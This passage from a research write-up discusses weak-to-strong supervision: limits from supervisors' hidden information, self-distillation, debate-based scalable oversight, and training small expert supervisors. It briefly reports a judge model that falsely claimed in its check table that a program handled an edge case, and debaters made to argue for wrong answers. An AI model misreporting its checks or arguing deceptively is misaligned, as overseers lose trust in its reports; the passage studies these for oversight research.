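| Final answer only | 61% | 59% |
| Empty reference | 37% | 41% |
| Solution to another problem | 32% | 37% |
| Nothing added | 37% | 50% |

The percentages are the share of continuations that reached the right answer. The solution raised the smaller model's share by 40 points, and comparison with the empty and unrelated references confirms that the gain came from the solution's content. For the larger model, the advantage was 17 points over the plain prompt but 30 over an unrelated solution, because irrelevant material lowered that model's accuracy. The uneven experiment should use the plain prompt as its baseline, since that is what the student will have. The advantage was also smaller for the more capable model, so a researcher who changes the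 student has to repeat the check.

Passing this check doesn't guarantee useful labels. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that extra context can widen the difference between teacher and student without making the supervision more useful. One reason is that the student may be unable to reproduce what the teacher does with the context.

### What labels cannot pass on

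Let x be the part of an item that both models see and z the part that only the supervisor sees. If the right answer depends on z as well as x, two items can look the same to the student and have different answers. The student can at best learn how often each answer is right given x, and then choose the more frequent one. Its accuracy therefore has an upper limit:

best accuracy from x = average over items of the highest P(answer | x)

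Suppose x settles the answer to 80% of the items and leaves two equally likely answers for the other 20%, where z settles which is correct. The supervisor sees z and can score 100%. The student doesn't see z, so it can get all of the 80% right but only half of the rest, which limits it to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. With four equally likely answers, the limit would be 85%. A larger student or more labels would not raise either limit.

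The same limit holds when the student learns to match the supervisor's probabilities. Hossain and colleagues and Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, each prove a version of it. The loss that training tries to reduce is the average divergence between the supervisor's probabilities and the student's, and it splits into two parts:

loss = divergence of the student from the supervisor's average answer given x + I(answer; z | x)

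The second part is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much z would reveal about the supervisor's answer to someone who already knows x. It doesn't depend on the student, so training can only reduce the first part. In the example, the supervisor is certain of its answer to every item that z decides, while the best the student can do is give each answer a probability of one half. This adds one bit of loss on each such item, or 0.2 bits averaged over all items, provided the student can identify these items from x.

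A student that answers "50–50" on those items has learned everything it could, and its uncertainty is useful to anyone who relies on it. Some training methods, such as adding the confidence term of Burns and colleagues, would probably push the student towards a firm answer on items where it can only guess. *DAPD* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models, where students with better-informed teachers learn to make confident predictions without the information that would support them. Giving both sides comparable information reduced the problem and preserved performance, so the researchers attribute it to the difference in information and not to the quality of the teacher alone.

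The limit also distorts the scores from the previous section. In the example, the strong ceiling is at most 90% because the ceiling model is also trained and tested without z. If it reaches 90%, the supervisor leads by 10 points, and the student can't retain any of that lead. The student's score for advantage retained would be 0 even with perfect training, which a reader could easily mistake for a failure of the method.

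Complementary knowledge can also err in the other direction, by crediting the supervisor with something it did not teach. The ceiling model guesses on the items that z decides and gets half of them wrong, which is 10% of all items. A student that guesses independently will get about half of those right, so its accuracy where only the supervisor is right would be about 50%. That is higher than the 42.2% that Goel and colleagues measured, even though the supervisor has taught the student nothing about these items. A second ceiling model trained with a new random seed would do equally well, so comparing the student with it would reveal the error.

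### Single facts and general rules

How much of the supervisor's advantage the student can keep depends on what kind of information z is. In the example of the hospital with its own treatment rules, the supervisor labels treatment decisions and x is a patient's notes. If z is the rulebook, the student can learn rules from the labels and apply them to new patients. If z is each patient's blood test, it applies only to that patient, and the student can learn from it only to the extent that the result can be predicted from the notes, for instance from the symptoms listed. Any further effect of the test on the labels looks like noise to the student. The student may memorise those labels, but that won't help it with new patients.

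The same distinction applies to tools. The output of a program follows from its code and input, so a supervisor with a code runner has no information that the student couldn't work out from x. The mutual information is therefore zero and the limit does not apply, though the student may still be unable to trace a long program without running it. This is also true of a calculator or a reference solution to a mathematics problem. A search engine can return either kind of information, such as the boiling point of a solvent, which may matter for many questions, or yesterday's closing price of one share, which probably matters for only one.

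A researcher can roughly estimate the highest accuracy achievable from x alone by having the best available model, or a human expert, answer the test questions using only x. If the solver scores 97%, the limit is at least 97%, and a student that stops at 85% is held back by its own ability or its training. A low score is less informative because the solver may have missed something in x.

The underlying theory comes from Vapnik and Vashist, who introduced learning using privileged information in 2009. In their framework, each training example includes the ordinary input, the label, and additional information from a teacher that will be missing at test time. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with biopsies. The input is an image of the tissue, the label is whether it is cancerous, and the privileged information is an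 oncologist's report on the image.

In theory, a suitable teacher can help the student learn from fewer examples. For a hard classification problem, the usual guarantee is that error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. With such a teacher, it may shrink in proportion to 1/n, so in the best case a thousand examples could reduce error as much as a million would otherwise. The student would learn faster, but its accuracy would still be limited by what can be learned from x.

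Lopez-Paz and colleagues combined this framework with distillation. They trained a teacher on the privileged information, had it label the examples with probabilities, and trained the student on the ordinary inputs and those labels. They also point out that the teacher in Vapnik's setting can be simpler than the student because it has much better information, whereas ordinary distillation uses a large teacher to train a small student. This setup is close to the design described here, in which a simple teacher has rich information that a more flexible student lacks.

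Their four simulations show which of the supervisor's information reaches the student. Each used a simple linear classifier and 200 training examples with 50 input variables, and was repeated 100 times. The last column below gives the advantage retained, calculated from the average accuracies, with the student trained on ordinary labels as the strong ceiling.

| What the teacher saw | Teacher | Student trained on ordinary labels | Student trained by the teacher | Advantage retained |
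|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact quantity behind noisy labels | 96% | 88% | 95% | 0.88 |
| The inputs without their noise | 90% | 68% | 70% | 0.09 |
| The three variables that matter, the same for every item | 98% | 89% | 97% | 0.89 |
| The three variables that matter, different for every item | 96% | 55% | 56% | 0.02 |

In the third simulation, the teacher knew which three of the 50 variables to use for every item, and the student learned this from the teacher's labels. In the fourth, a random draw selected three new variables for each item, and the student gained nothing. Lopez-Paz and colleagues note that a linear student doesn't suit this problem. But a more flexible student would have much the same difficulty, since nothing in its input indicates which variables were drawn.

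In the second simulation, the student's inputs x contain as much noise as signal, so even a perfect classifier using them would get only 75% of the items right. The teacher led the ordinary student by 22 points, but the student could gain at most 7 of those from its inputs. It gained 2, which was not statistically significant.

In the third simulation, the student did better with the teacher's labels than with the correct ones. A correct label gives only a yes or no, while the teacher's probabilities also show how close each item is to the boundary between the two. With 200 examples, that made a large difference. In a weak-to-strong experiment, training on the supervisor's labels can work better than training on correct ones only if the supervisor's labels contain information that correct ones lack, so a researcher who wants the student to exceed the strong ceiling should keep the supervisor's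 probabilities instead of rounding them. If the supervisor's labels are plain answers, the ceiling model is trained on better labels by design, and the elicitation ceiling is the fairer comparison.

A supervisor's extra information helps the student less as the training data grows. Lopez-Paz and colleagues used full-size images of handwritten digits to help a student that saw only shrunken copies. The student improved clearly with 300 or 500 examples, but the gain diminished as they added more. The language tasks of Burns and colleagues often have thousands of labelled examples, so the ceiling model may learn rules on its own that it would miss in a small sample.

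### Better-informed teachers for language models

In 2026, privileged information became a popular way to train language models to reason. In on-policy self-distillation, a student model attempts a problem without help. The teacher, a copy of the same model that has read the reference solution, then gives its own probabilities for each next word or word fragment in the attempt. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews this method and counts more than two hundred works in the field. The teacher is no more capable than the student, so its only advantage is information. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the teacher would also be less capable than the student, but these studies are the best evidence so far on whether language models can absorb what a better-informed teacher knows.

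Yang and colleagues found that students absorb a teacher's extra information badly if training goes on for long. In their experiment with a Qwen model of 8 billion parameters, accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 training steps and then declined. The model also increasingly referred to a "reference solution" that it had never seen. In one answer, it did its own calculation and then doubted the result because it did not match this imagined solution. Yang and colleagues attribute both effects to the student's inability to see the solution the teacher sees. Early in training, the student benefits from moving towards the teacher's average answer. Once it is close to that average, most of what remains in each training example is specific to the unseen solution, and the student starts to learn accidental links between problems and solutions.

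In a weak-to-strong experiment with yes/no labels, the student could not pick up phrases like "the reference solution" from the teacher, because it sees only the labels. It could still memorise labels it cannot derive, and its accuracy on new items might rise and then fall in the same way. Measuring accuracy several times during training would show whether this happens, though the researcher is not allowed to use those measurements to decide when to stop.

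The benefit of a reference solution also shrank as the student became more able. Hossain and colleagues report that standard self-distillation improved competition mathematics scores by 3.05 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 1.98 points at 4 billion and 0.14 at 8 billion. Training only on attempts that had reached the right answer raised the gain to between 3.2 and 3.8 points at all three sizes. The reference solution hardly helps the teacher on those attempts, since the smallest model could finish 95% of them correctly without it. Supervision therefore worked best where the teacher's private information mattered least. This fits the limit, but it counts against using reference solutions to give the supervisor a lead that the student can inherit.

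*DOPD* (2026) compares several kinds of privileged information a teacher can have. Students did worse when the teacher knew the final answer than when it had no privileged information. Hints that listed the steps without carrying them out gave the largest improvement on language tasks, 8.3 points on one measure and 10.4 on another. A list of steps is closer to a rule than an answer is, since the student can try similar steps on a new problem.

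Penaloza and colleagues successfully used another kind of hint in multi-step tasks such as customer service and travel planning. The hints came from a more capable model's successful attempts and consisted of the full tool calls, only the tool names, or a summary that the trained model wrote. One set of weights served as teacher and student at the same time, so that the teacher learned to use the hints while staying close to what the student could do. The students outperformed models trained in the standard way on the capable model's full reasoning. The hints reveal steps that apply to many customers, such as looking up an account before changing an order.

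Robert and Qader borrow a criterion from robotics that covers most of these results: privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it will have at test time. In one of their examples, a driving system learned with access to the exact layout of the road and the traffic, then trained a second system that had only a camera. This worked because the camera images show where the other cars are. Robert and Qader acknowledge that their ranking of information by risk has only partial support. The criterion is also more informative about what a student can learn than about how much it will learn, but it's a sensible test to apply before choosing an aid for the supervisor.

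### Hidden information in oversight research

Research on scalable oversight has used information gaps for years, but usually the model being supervised has the extra information. In an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024), two copies of a strong model read a long passage and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. A weaker judge who couldn't see the passage chose between the answers after reading the arguments and short quotations that a tool had verified. The judge chose more accurately with a debate than without one. The passage represented whatever a future AI system might know that its human overseers don't.

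Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, consider withholding information an artificial way to make a judge weak. They argue that advanced AI systems will probably also surpass people in mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge, so the gap in an experiment should come from several capabilities and not from missing information alone. They ran debates on nine tasks. In three, the judge could not see an article that the debaters could. In the other six, one of which included images, nothing was hidden and the judge's only handicap was being a weaker model. All the debaters in the main experiments were Gemini 1.5 Pro.

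| Judge | Debate compared with no help, article hidden | Debate compared with no help, nothing hidden (text only) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | better | worse |

The results support their objection. Debate helped fairly reliably when the judge lacked the article, because the debaters could quote the missing parts. When the judge lacked ability, the benefit was small or absent. The last row is a special case because the judge was the same model as the debaters. The difference on the image task was also not significant. A method that closes a gap in information may do little for a gap in ability, so an experiment with only an information gap would make the method look more effective than it is.

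The objection has less force against uneven weak-to-strong experiments. Khan and colleagues' design uses missing information to represent the overseer's weakness, whereas the uneven design uses extra information to represent the supervisor's strength, and the supervisor's weakness comes from a real difference between a small model and a large one. Much of what people know and AI systems don't is also simply information, such as what a doctor found when she examined a patient. The objection does apply to human strengths that consist of skill or judgement, because a supervisor with a reference solution can match the accuracy of an expert's labels but will make different mistakes.

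Kenton and colleagues also tested judges that could read the article themselves, without a debate. Every judge, including the weakest, did best in this condition. The researchers conclude that information is best used directly, even by a weak model. This is encouraging for the uneven design because it suggests that a source text can greatly improve a small supervisor's performance in the chosen domain.

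Tools have appeared as a gap more recently. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, gave a calculator to the models that argue but not to the judge, a small version of GPT-4o, and tested them on 100 school mathematics problems. The tool therefore widened the stronger side's lead. They scored each form of oversight by how much it pays a model to tell the truth:

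agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after a model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability it gives the false answer after a model has argued for that one. If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is 0.29. Debate scored highest, and a single adviser whom the judge could question did worse than a judge working alone. The study is small and was designed to compare forms of oversight, so it provides little evidence about the effect of calculators themselves.

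Their reason for not using the judge's accuracy matters for any experiment with hidden information. A judge who hears a debate about a hidden text learns some of the text, unlike a judge working alone, so higher accuracy after a debate may reflect the extra information rather than better oversight. Comparing students of aided and unaided supervisors has the same weakness if the researcher wants to evaluate a training method. Testing each method with the same aid would avoid this problem.

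Information and tools help a supervisor only if it uses them. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this with programming and logic puzzles where nothing was hidden from the judge. One model proposed and defended an answer, and in the debate condition a critic also examined it. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 14 to 16 points in three of five model pairings, on a score that weights right and wrong answers equally, and made almost no difference in the other two.

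Success required a critic that was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a judge that checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In one failure, the critic correctly pointed out that a program would give the wrong result for an input of 0. The judge wrote out a table of checks, falsely claimed in it that the program handled this case separately, and accepted the program. A judge with a code runner could have settled the matter by running the program on 0. Kenton and colleagues suggest giving judges tools, which might help in cases like this, provided the judge runs the right test.

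As Elasky and colleagues say, five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and one of the gains shrank when they simplified the judge's instructions. Their advice is similar to the check in step 2. Before using a critic, they would measure on a small labelled sample whether the critic outperforms the judge, and read some transcripts to see whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. The equivalent test for a supervisor with a reference solution is to change the solution and see whether the supervisor's labels change.

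Oversight researchers also handicap models on purpose to save time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* used people for sandwiching, which can take each participant tens of minutes per question. Replacing the non-expert with a model that can read only short texts cuts the time for such experiments from weeks to hours. When a document is too long for this model to read in full, it might question a model that can read longer texts, with a warning that the other model isn't always trustworthy.

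If a supervisor and student differ only in ability and neither has a reason to mislead, the weaker model's best strategy is to ask the stronger one and believe the answer, so no oversight takes place. Experimenters usually avoid this by making the stronger model argue for wrong answers some of the time. An uneven gap also partly solves the problem, because deferring to the student would reduce accuracy in domains where the supervisor leads. To create such a gap, researchers can reverse the handicap by giving the small supervisor the whole document and the large student only an extract. A skilled enough student would have to be able to answer the questions from the extract, or it would learn to guess.

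## Small supervisors trained as experts in chosen domains

A researcher can also create an uneven gap by training a small supervisor heavily in one domain and lightly or not at all in the others. A reference solution helps a supervisor only while it is in the prompt, whereas this training puts the advantage in the supervisor's weights. The supervisor is given no information about an item that the student doesn't also have.

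Training the supervisor as an expert removes the limit that hidden information imposes. Once training has fixed the supervisor's weights, its label depends only on the item x, so there is no hidden z for the student to guess. A capable enough student could in principle learn to answer new questions as the expert does. In practice, as with hidden information, this works for general rules but not for single facts. If the expert has memorised the birthdays of 1,000 people, its labels for 500 of them contain no information about the other 500. The test would have to ask about the first 500 in a new way, such as which of two people was born first.

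Every supervisor in the usual experiment is already an expert in a weak sense, because it has trained on the task. Goel and colleagues illustrate this with a student at 60% accuracy that learns from a fine-tuned teacher at 70% and reaches 75%. That teacher outperforms the untrained student, but probably not the strong ceiling. To outperform the ceiling as well, the expert needs training material that the student never gets, such as textbooks or many more worked examples.

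Small models can gain a lot from such material. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter model propose its own ways of studying each document, such as paraphrasing it or linking its facts to related ones. They used these methods to generate about 4 billion words of study text, then trained the model on it.

| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Obscure Wikipedia facts | Finance, finding facts | Finance, all questions |
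|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7% | 4% | 6% |
| Trained on the documents alone | 16% | 18% | 10% |
| Trained on the study text | 63% | 66% | 27% |
| Untrained, with the documents in its prompt | 66% | 85% | 44% |

On the Wikipedia questions, the trained model did almost as well from memory as the untrained one did when given the documents. It improved much less on the full set of finance questions, many of which require reasoning. Training therefore gives a small model a lead in knowledge more easily than a lead in reasoning.

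That lead can be large. After training on generated text about all of Wikipedia, a model of the same size outperformed a Llama model with 405 billion parameters on factual questions. *It's All Training* (2026) reports a similar result at a smaller scale, with a model of 600 million parameters beating one six times larger on facts about Wikipedia entities. But the larger model wasn't first trained on correct labels in either comparison, so neither shows that the small model would beat the strong ceiling.

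### The protocol, step by step

The target can be the invented supervisor that scores 90 in medicine, 60 in law and 45 in programming. Each question should have four options, because a score of 45 on yes/no questions would be worse than guessing.

1. **Choose the domains.** The researcher picks domains that share little content, since expertise in one would otherwise raise the supervisor's score in another. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, sorted the subjects of the exam benchmark MMLU into 10 categories with little shared information, which would be a useful starting point. She divides the questions in each domain into separate sets for training the supervisors, labelling and testing.
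2. **Measure the student.** She scores the untrained student in each domain, then trains at least two copies on correct labels with different random seeds. One gives the strong ceiling, and the other shows how many of its errors a second run would correct by chance.
3. **Train the supervisor.** The small model gets a lot of material in medicine, some in law and little or none in programming. Lin and colleagues mixed in 10% ordinary pretraining text to keep the model from deteriorating, and the same precaution makes sense here.
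4. **Check its profile.** She tests the supervisor on held-out questions and adjusts the amount of training until the scores are close to 90, 60 and 45. With 1,000 questions per domain, the standard error is between 1 and 1.6 points. If the supervisor doesn't clearly beat the ceiling in medicine, she needs a better expert or a different domain.
5. **Label new questions.** The supervisor labels the same number of questions in each domain. The student will see the questions and the labels, with no indication of where the supervisor is an expert.
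6. **Train the student.** It trains on all three domains mixed together. The researcher fixes the stopping rule in advance and saves copies of the student along the way.
7. **Score each domain separately.** She reports the advantage retained in medicine and the damage done in the other two, along with the student's accuracy on items that only the supervisor gets right.

In step 3, the expert's domain should be fairly small. When Lin and colleagues added 4 and then 16 times as many documents to the training set, the model's recall of the original documents fell substantially. They recovered it by raising the learning rate and adding much more ordinary text, which makes training considerably longer.

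The stopping rule in step 6 matters more here than in the usual experiment. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) cites a finding by Gekhman and colleagues that models learn unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones during fine-tuning. Stopping early helps a student avoid its supervisor's errors, but it could end training before the student has picked up the facts that only the supervisor has learned. If so, the best stopping point would come later in medicine than in programming. The saved copies would show whether this happens.

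### The matched control and the rotation

The uneven supervisor's matched control is 65% accurate in every domain. To build it, the researcher trains the same small model on a moderate amount of material in each domain, adjusting each amount separately. If the two supervisors each label 1,000 questions per domain, both give 1,950 correct labels and 1,050 wrong ones.

A single comparison can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the domain. If the student keeps most of the expert's lead in medicine, that could be because medicine is easy to learn from labels. A researcher can rule this out by training three uneven supervisors, each an expert in a different domain.

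| Supervisor | Medicine | Law | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expert | 90 | 60 | 45 | 65 |
| Legal expert | 45 | 90 | 60 | 65 |
| Programming expert | 60 | 45 | 90 | 65 |
| Matched control | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

Each domain now appears once at each level of accuracy, so its difficulty cancels out when she averages over the three experts. The rotation doesn't cancel everything, because the medical expert, for example, is always better at law than at programming. If that pairing matters, she would also have to train supervisors with the other three orders.

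Suppose the students of the uneven supervisors average 72 across the domains, while the control's student averages 76. This doesn't necessarily mean that the domains affected one another. Let f(s) be the student's score in a domain after training on labels with accuracy s, and suppose that nothing else matters. The averages to compare are then

uneven: [f(90) + f(60) + f(45)] / 3

matched: f(65)

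If f is a straight line, the two are equal. But if f(90) is 84, f(60) is 73 and f(45) is 59, the uneven average is 72, which is 4 points below an f(65) of 76. The student's score falls faster when the labels are poor, so the bad labels in one domain lower the average more than the good labels in another raise it.

To find out whether the domains interact, she can train separate students on one domain at a time, using the same labels. If these students and the student trained on all the domains both average 72, mixing the domains made no difference. If the student with mixed training averages only 68 instead, the bad programming labels probably harmed its learning in the other domains, perhaps by teaching it to imitate the supervisor in general.

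### Random errors at the same accuracy

The matched control keeps the average error rate fixed, but the uneven supervisor's errors may follow a different pattern. A small model that barely knows programming will tend to make the same mistake on similar questions, and the student can learn that mistake. The student can't learn random errors this way. At 45% accuracy with four options, random errors give each wrong option about 18% of the labels. The right answer is still the most common label, so a student that sees many similar questions can average the errors away.

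A second control separates the error rate from the pattern. The rotation already provides an expert in each domain, and the researcher can corrupt its labels at random until they reach the required accuracy. The share of correct labels to replace is

share replaced = 1 − target accuracy / expert's accuracy

She replaces a third of the legal expert's correct labels on law with a wrong option chosen at random, which lowers accuracy from 90% to 60%. She does the same to half of the programming expert's correct labels on programming, which lowers accuracy to 45%. Together with the medical expert's unaltered labels on medicine, these labels match the medical expert's own accuracy of 90% on medicine, 60% on law and 45% on programming, but most of the errors are now random. If the supervisors give probabilities, she swaps the probability of the right option with that of a wrong one, so that all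 the labels have the same form.

If the student does equally well with both sets, the error rate explains the result. If it does much better with the random errors, the pattern of the real supervisor's mistakes caused part of the harm. The original weak-to-strong experiments give some reason to expect the second outcome, since a student there did much better when the same number of errors were random. To tell whether the pattern of errors matters more for uneven supervisors than for uniform ones, she would also need a random version of the matched control, made by replacing 28% of each expert's correct labels.

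The three experts, the matched control and a random version of each of these four give eight sets of labels. Three seeds per set would require 24 students, plus the ceiling models. The closest published experiment is probably *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), which also trained specialised weak supervisors, but did so to combine them.

### When the student already knows what the expert was taught

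The main obstacle is that the large model's pretraining may already have covered the material the small expert was trained on. If the student can readily use that knowledge, the strong ceiling will be higher than the expert's score, and step 4 will reveal the problem. The problem is harder to notice if the student has the knowledge but doesn't use it well, because the expert's labels then only bring it out, and the researcher would mistake this for teaching. Pretraining leakage already makes the usual experiments look too favourable, and here it would undermine the measurement the experiment is designed to make.

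One remedy is to choose obscure topics. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that a model's factual recall depends on its size and on how common the topic is in the training data, and that larger models gain mainly on rarer topics. Its fitted curve accounts for about 60% of the variation across 16 models, which is enough to help choose topics but not to show that a particular student doesn't know them. There are four stronger ways to keep knowledge from the student.

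**Invented facts.** A student model cannot have been trained on facts about a country that the researcher has just invented, but teaching those facts to the supervisor is difficult. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports an attempt to teach 40 false facts to a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters by training it on documents that stated them. The model treated 8% of the facts as true after training on one document per fact, 28% with 100 documents and only 32% with 500. Facts about invented people or places may be easier to teach because they don't contradict anything the model has learned. For a weak-to-strong experiment, an invented system of rules is better than a list of facts. The supervisor could be trained on the invented country's tax code and label 2,000 cases, and the student could then apply the rules to new cases.

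Researchers can train the small supervisor on events, laws or software that appeared after the student's training data ends. This material is real, so they don't have to write it themselves. But the student may predict some of the answers from earlier events, and developers don't always state exactly when their training data ends. The supervisor's advantage is also temporary, because the training data of the next model researchers want to use as a student will probably include the same material.

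**Filtered pretraining.** Pretraining a student on data that excludes a domain is too expensive for most researchers, but *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes publicly released models with 6.9 billion parameters, some trained on all the data and others without certain biology texts. A filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart would make a good pair of students for the same biology expert. The filtered model would have to learn the missing biology from the expert's labels, while the unfiltered one could also use what it learned in pretraining, so comparing them would show how much of an apparent gain in ordinary students comes from pretraining. The filters target knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons, so the researcher would have to find harmless topics that the filters also removed. She should avoid the models trained on deliberately corrupted biology documents, because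 they have learned errors in addition to lacking knowledge.

*DETER* (2026) describes a related but less suitable method, which repeatedly suppresses a domain during pretraining so that a model needs more fine-tuning to learn it later. If a student trained this way learned little from the expert, the suppression could be the reason.

**Unlearning** means training a finished model to lose knowledge of a chosen subject. It takes much less compute than repeating the pretraining, and afterwards the model does badly on questions about the subject. But the model may only have become worse at expressing what it knows.

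Deeb and Roger tested this with sets of facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of major events in the 20th century. They applied three unlearning methods to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They then retrained it on the correct answers to 628 of the questions and tested it on 157 others. If the knowledge had really gone, learning when one event took place should not help with a different event. They measured

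recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining / original model's accuracy after the same retraining

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods, as long as they had done little damage to the model's other knowledge. Most of the facts were therefore still in the weights. Two of the methods worked much better on invented birthdays that the model had learned through fine-tuning, with recovery rates below 35%. Unfortunately, a large student's knowledge comes mostly from pretraining.

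*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also reports that unlearned models tend to regain forgotten content even when trained on separate, harmless data. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that training small unlearned networks on unrelated material moved their weights back along the path they had taken during unlearning.

In a weak-to-strong experiment, training on the expert's labels could have the same effect as this retraining. An unlearned student might start at 30% in medicine and rise to 75%. The researcher would credit the expert with most of the gain, though almost any medical labels could have restored the student's accuracy. Unlearned models are therefore poor students unless someone finds a method that removes the knowledge.

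Deeb and Roger's procedure is also a good test of whether a student lacks the expert's knowledge. The researcher trains a spare copy of the student on correct answers about some of the expert's facts, then tests it on other, independent facts. If the copy's accuracy rises well above guessing, the student already had some of that knowledge. When Deeb and Roger did this with a model that had never been trained on the invented birthdays, its accuracy reached at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

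A student that has the knowledge could still pass the test if each fact is hidden in a different part of the network. The test also fails for rules and skills, where learning some cases is supposed to help with others. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example of an ability that can't be divided into independent parts. For a tax code, the researcher has to either rely on having invented it or compare a filtered student with an unfiltered one.

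### What a student can combine

Even a student that lacks the expert's knowledge has abilities of its own to contribute. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse such a case mathematically. The right answer is the sum of an easy part and a hard part:

y = σₑ(x · βₑ) + σₕ(x · βₕ)

Here x is a list of random inputs, and βₑ and βₕ are two perpendicular directions in the space of inputs, each representing a skill. To learn a skill, a network has to align its weights with the corresponding direction. The functions σₑ and σₕ determine how x's position along each direction affects the answer.

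A direction is easy if the answer has an overall upward or downward trend along it, as with σ(z) = z. A simple hard example is σ(z) = z² − 1, which has the same value for z and −z, so the rising half cancels the falling half and there is no overall trend to detect. (The formal measure is the information exponent, which is 1 for the easy function and at least 2 for the hard one.)

The teacher is a small two-layer network that starts from random weights and takes one training step on correct labels. Moniri and Hassani prove that, as the number of inputs and examples grows, the teacher's weights align with the easy direction but not the hard one. To represent broad pretraining, the student starts with weights partly aligned with the hard direction. After one training step on the teacher's labels, the student is aligned with both directions.

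Their example is a conversation in an unfamiliar language. Vocabulary and grammar are straightforward but specific to the language, so a student can't learn them from other tasks, whereas logical reasoning is difficult but useful everywhere. The student already has the reasoning and learns the language from the teacher.

This is an uneven gap within a single task, and the result supports using small experts as long as their advantage is specific and easy to learn. It doesn't suggest that labels could pass on a hard skill, because the single training step that failed to teach the teacher the hard direction would presumably also fail to teach it to a student. An expert in the rules of an invented tax code therefore seems a better choice than a small model that is unusually good at proofs, which would also be harder to build.

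Theorem 11 establishes only the alignment of the weights and doesn't quantify how much more accurate the student becomes. The simulations in the main paper cover only its simpler linear models. Moniri and Hassani also warn that training for too long on the teacher's labels can make the student forget the hard direction. In an uneven experiment, this would appear as damage to an ability the student had before training, possibly while it was still learning from the expert.

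### Critiques instead of labels

An expert competent in only part of a task may have trouble giving the whole task a single label. For example, the medical expert might recognise a dangerous dose limit in a program that calculates drug doses but be unable to tell whether the code handles missing data. A critique would let it point out the dose limit and leave the rest to the student.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested critiques from weaker models. The strong model answered a question, the weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. The science and instruction tests used a Phi-4 model with 14 billion parameters and a critic with 3.8 billion, while the mathematics test used a Qwen model with 8 billion and a Qwen critic with 1.7 billion. The columns for 16 attempts show how often at least one attempt was correct.

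| Test | One attempt, alone | One attempt, with critic | 16 attempts, alone | 16 attempts, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Following instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| Competition mathematics | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The mathematics critic could solve only 40% of the problems by itself, so it helped the strong model with a task at which it was much worse than that model. But there were only 60 problems, and the gain on a single attempt was just two problems. The strong model also got a second try only when it had a critic. Jin and colleagues did not report how well it does when it revises without a critique, so some of the improvement may come from revising alone.

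The content of the critiques did matter. With 16 attempts at the science questions, the strong model reached 92.4% when the researchers reused a critique that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, 87.4% with a random critique, and 83.3% with one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. The last score was slightly lower than the strong model's score on its own.

Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to keep the benefit without the critic. In each round, the strong model wrote eight answers to each question, the weak model criticised them, and the strong model revised them. A filter kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct and the critique was relevant and useful. The strong model then trained by on-policy self-distillation, with the remaining critiques as privileged information.

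On following instructions, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. For science, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 129 questions, using critiques from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and tested it on another 121. Its average accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% in epoch 5, then fell to 39.3% by epoch 9. The headline gains are probably too high because they use the best results during training, which were selected and measured on the same questions.

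The filter is a bigger problem for using this as a weak-to-strong method. It depends on whether the revised answer is correct, so correct answers influence the student's training, which Ansh's rule forbids. The results also don't include a student trained on the weak model's labels. They show that weak critiques can be useful, but not that they work better than weak labels or would work without a reliable check.

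We don't yet know whether critiques suit an uneven supervisor, because Jin and colleagues didn't give their critics a domain where they were stronger than the student. One advantage of a critique is that it can state a fact directly. The medical expert can write that a dose is too high for a child, whereas a student that sees only labels would have to infer the rule from many examples. The expert can also decline to comment on code. For this to work, it has to recognise what is outside its expertise, and the student must not treat its silence as approval. The results with misleading critiques suggest that a small model that criticises everything with equal confidence would do harm outside its domain.

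The protocol could test this with tasks that combine two domains, such as the dosing program. The medical expert would supply labels to one student and critiques to another, and the researcher would score the medical and programming parts of the students' answers separately. To avoid using correct answers, she could replace the filter with the expert's verdict on the medical part of each revision. A third student should revise its answers without critiques, to show how much revision achieves on its own. Critiques would be better if they improved the medical parts at least as much as labels did and damaged the code less.

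## Several weak supervisors with different specialties

A single specialist supervisor gives the student good labels in one domain and poor ones everywhere else. To get good labels in more domains, the researcher can train several small supervisors, each in a different domain, and try to take each label from the supervisor whose specialty best matches the item.

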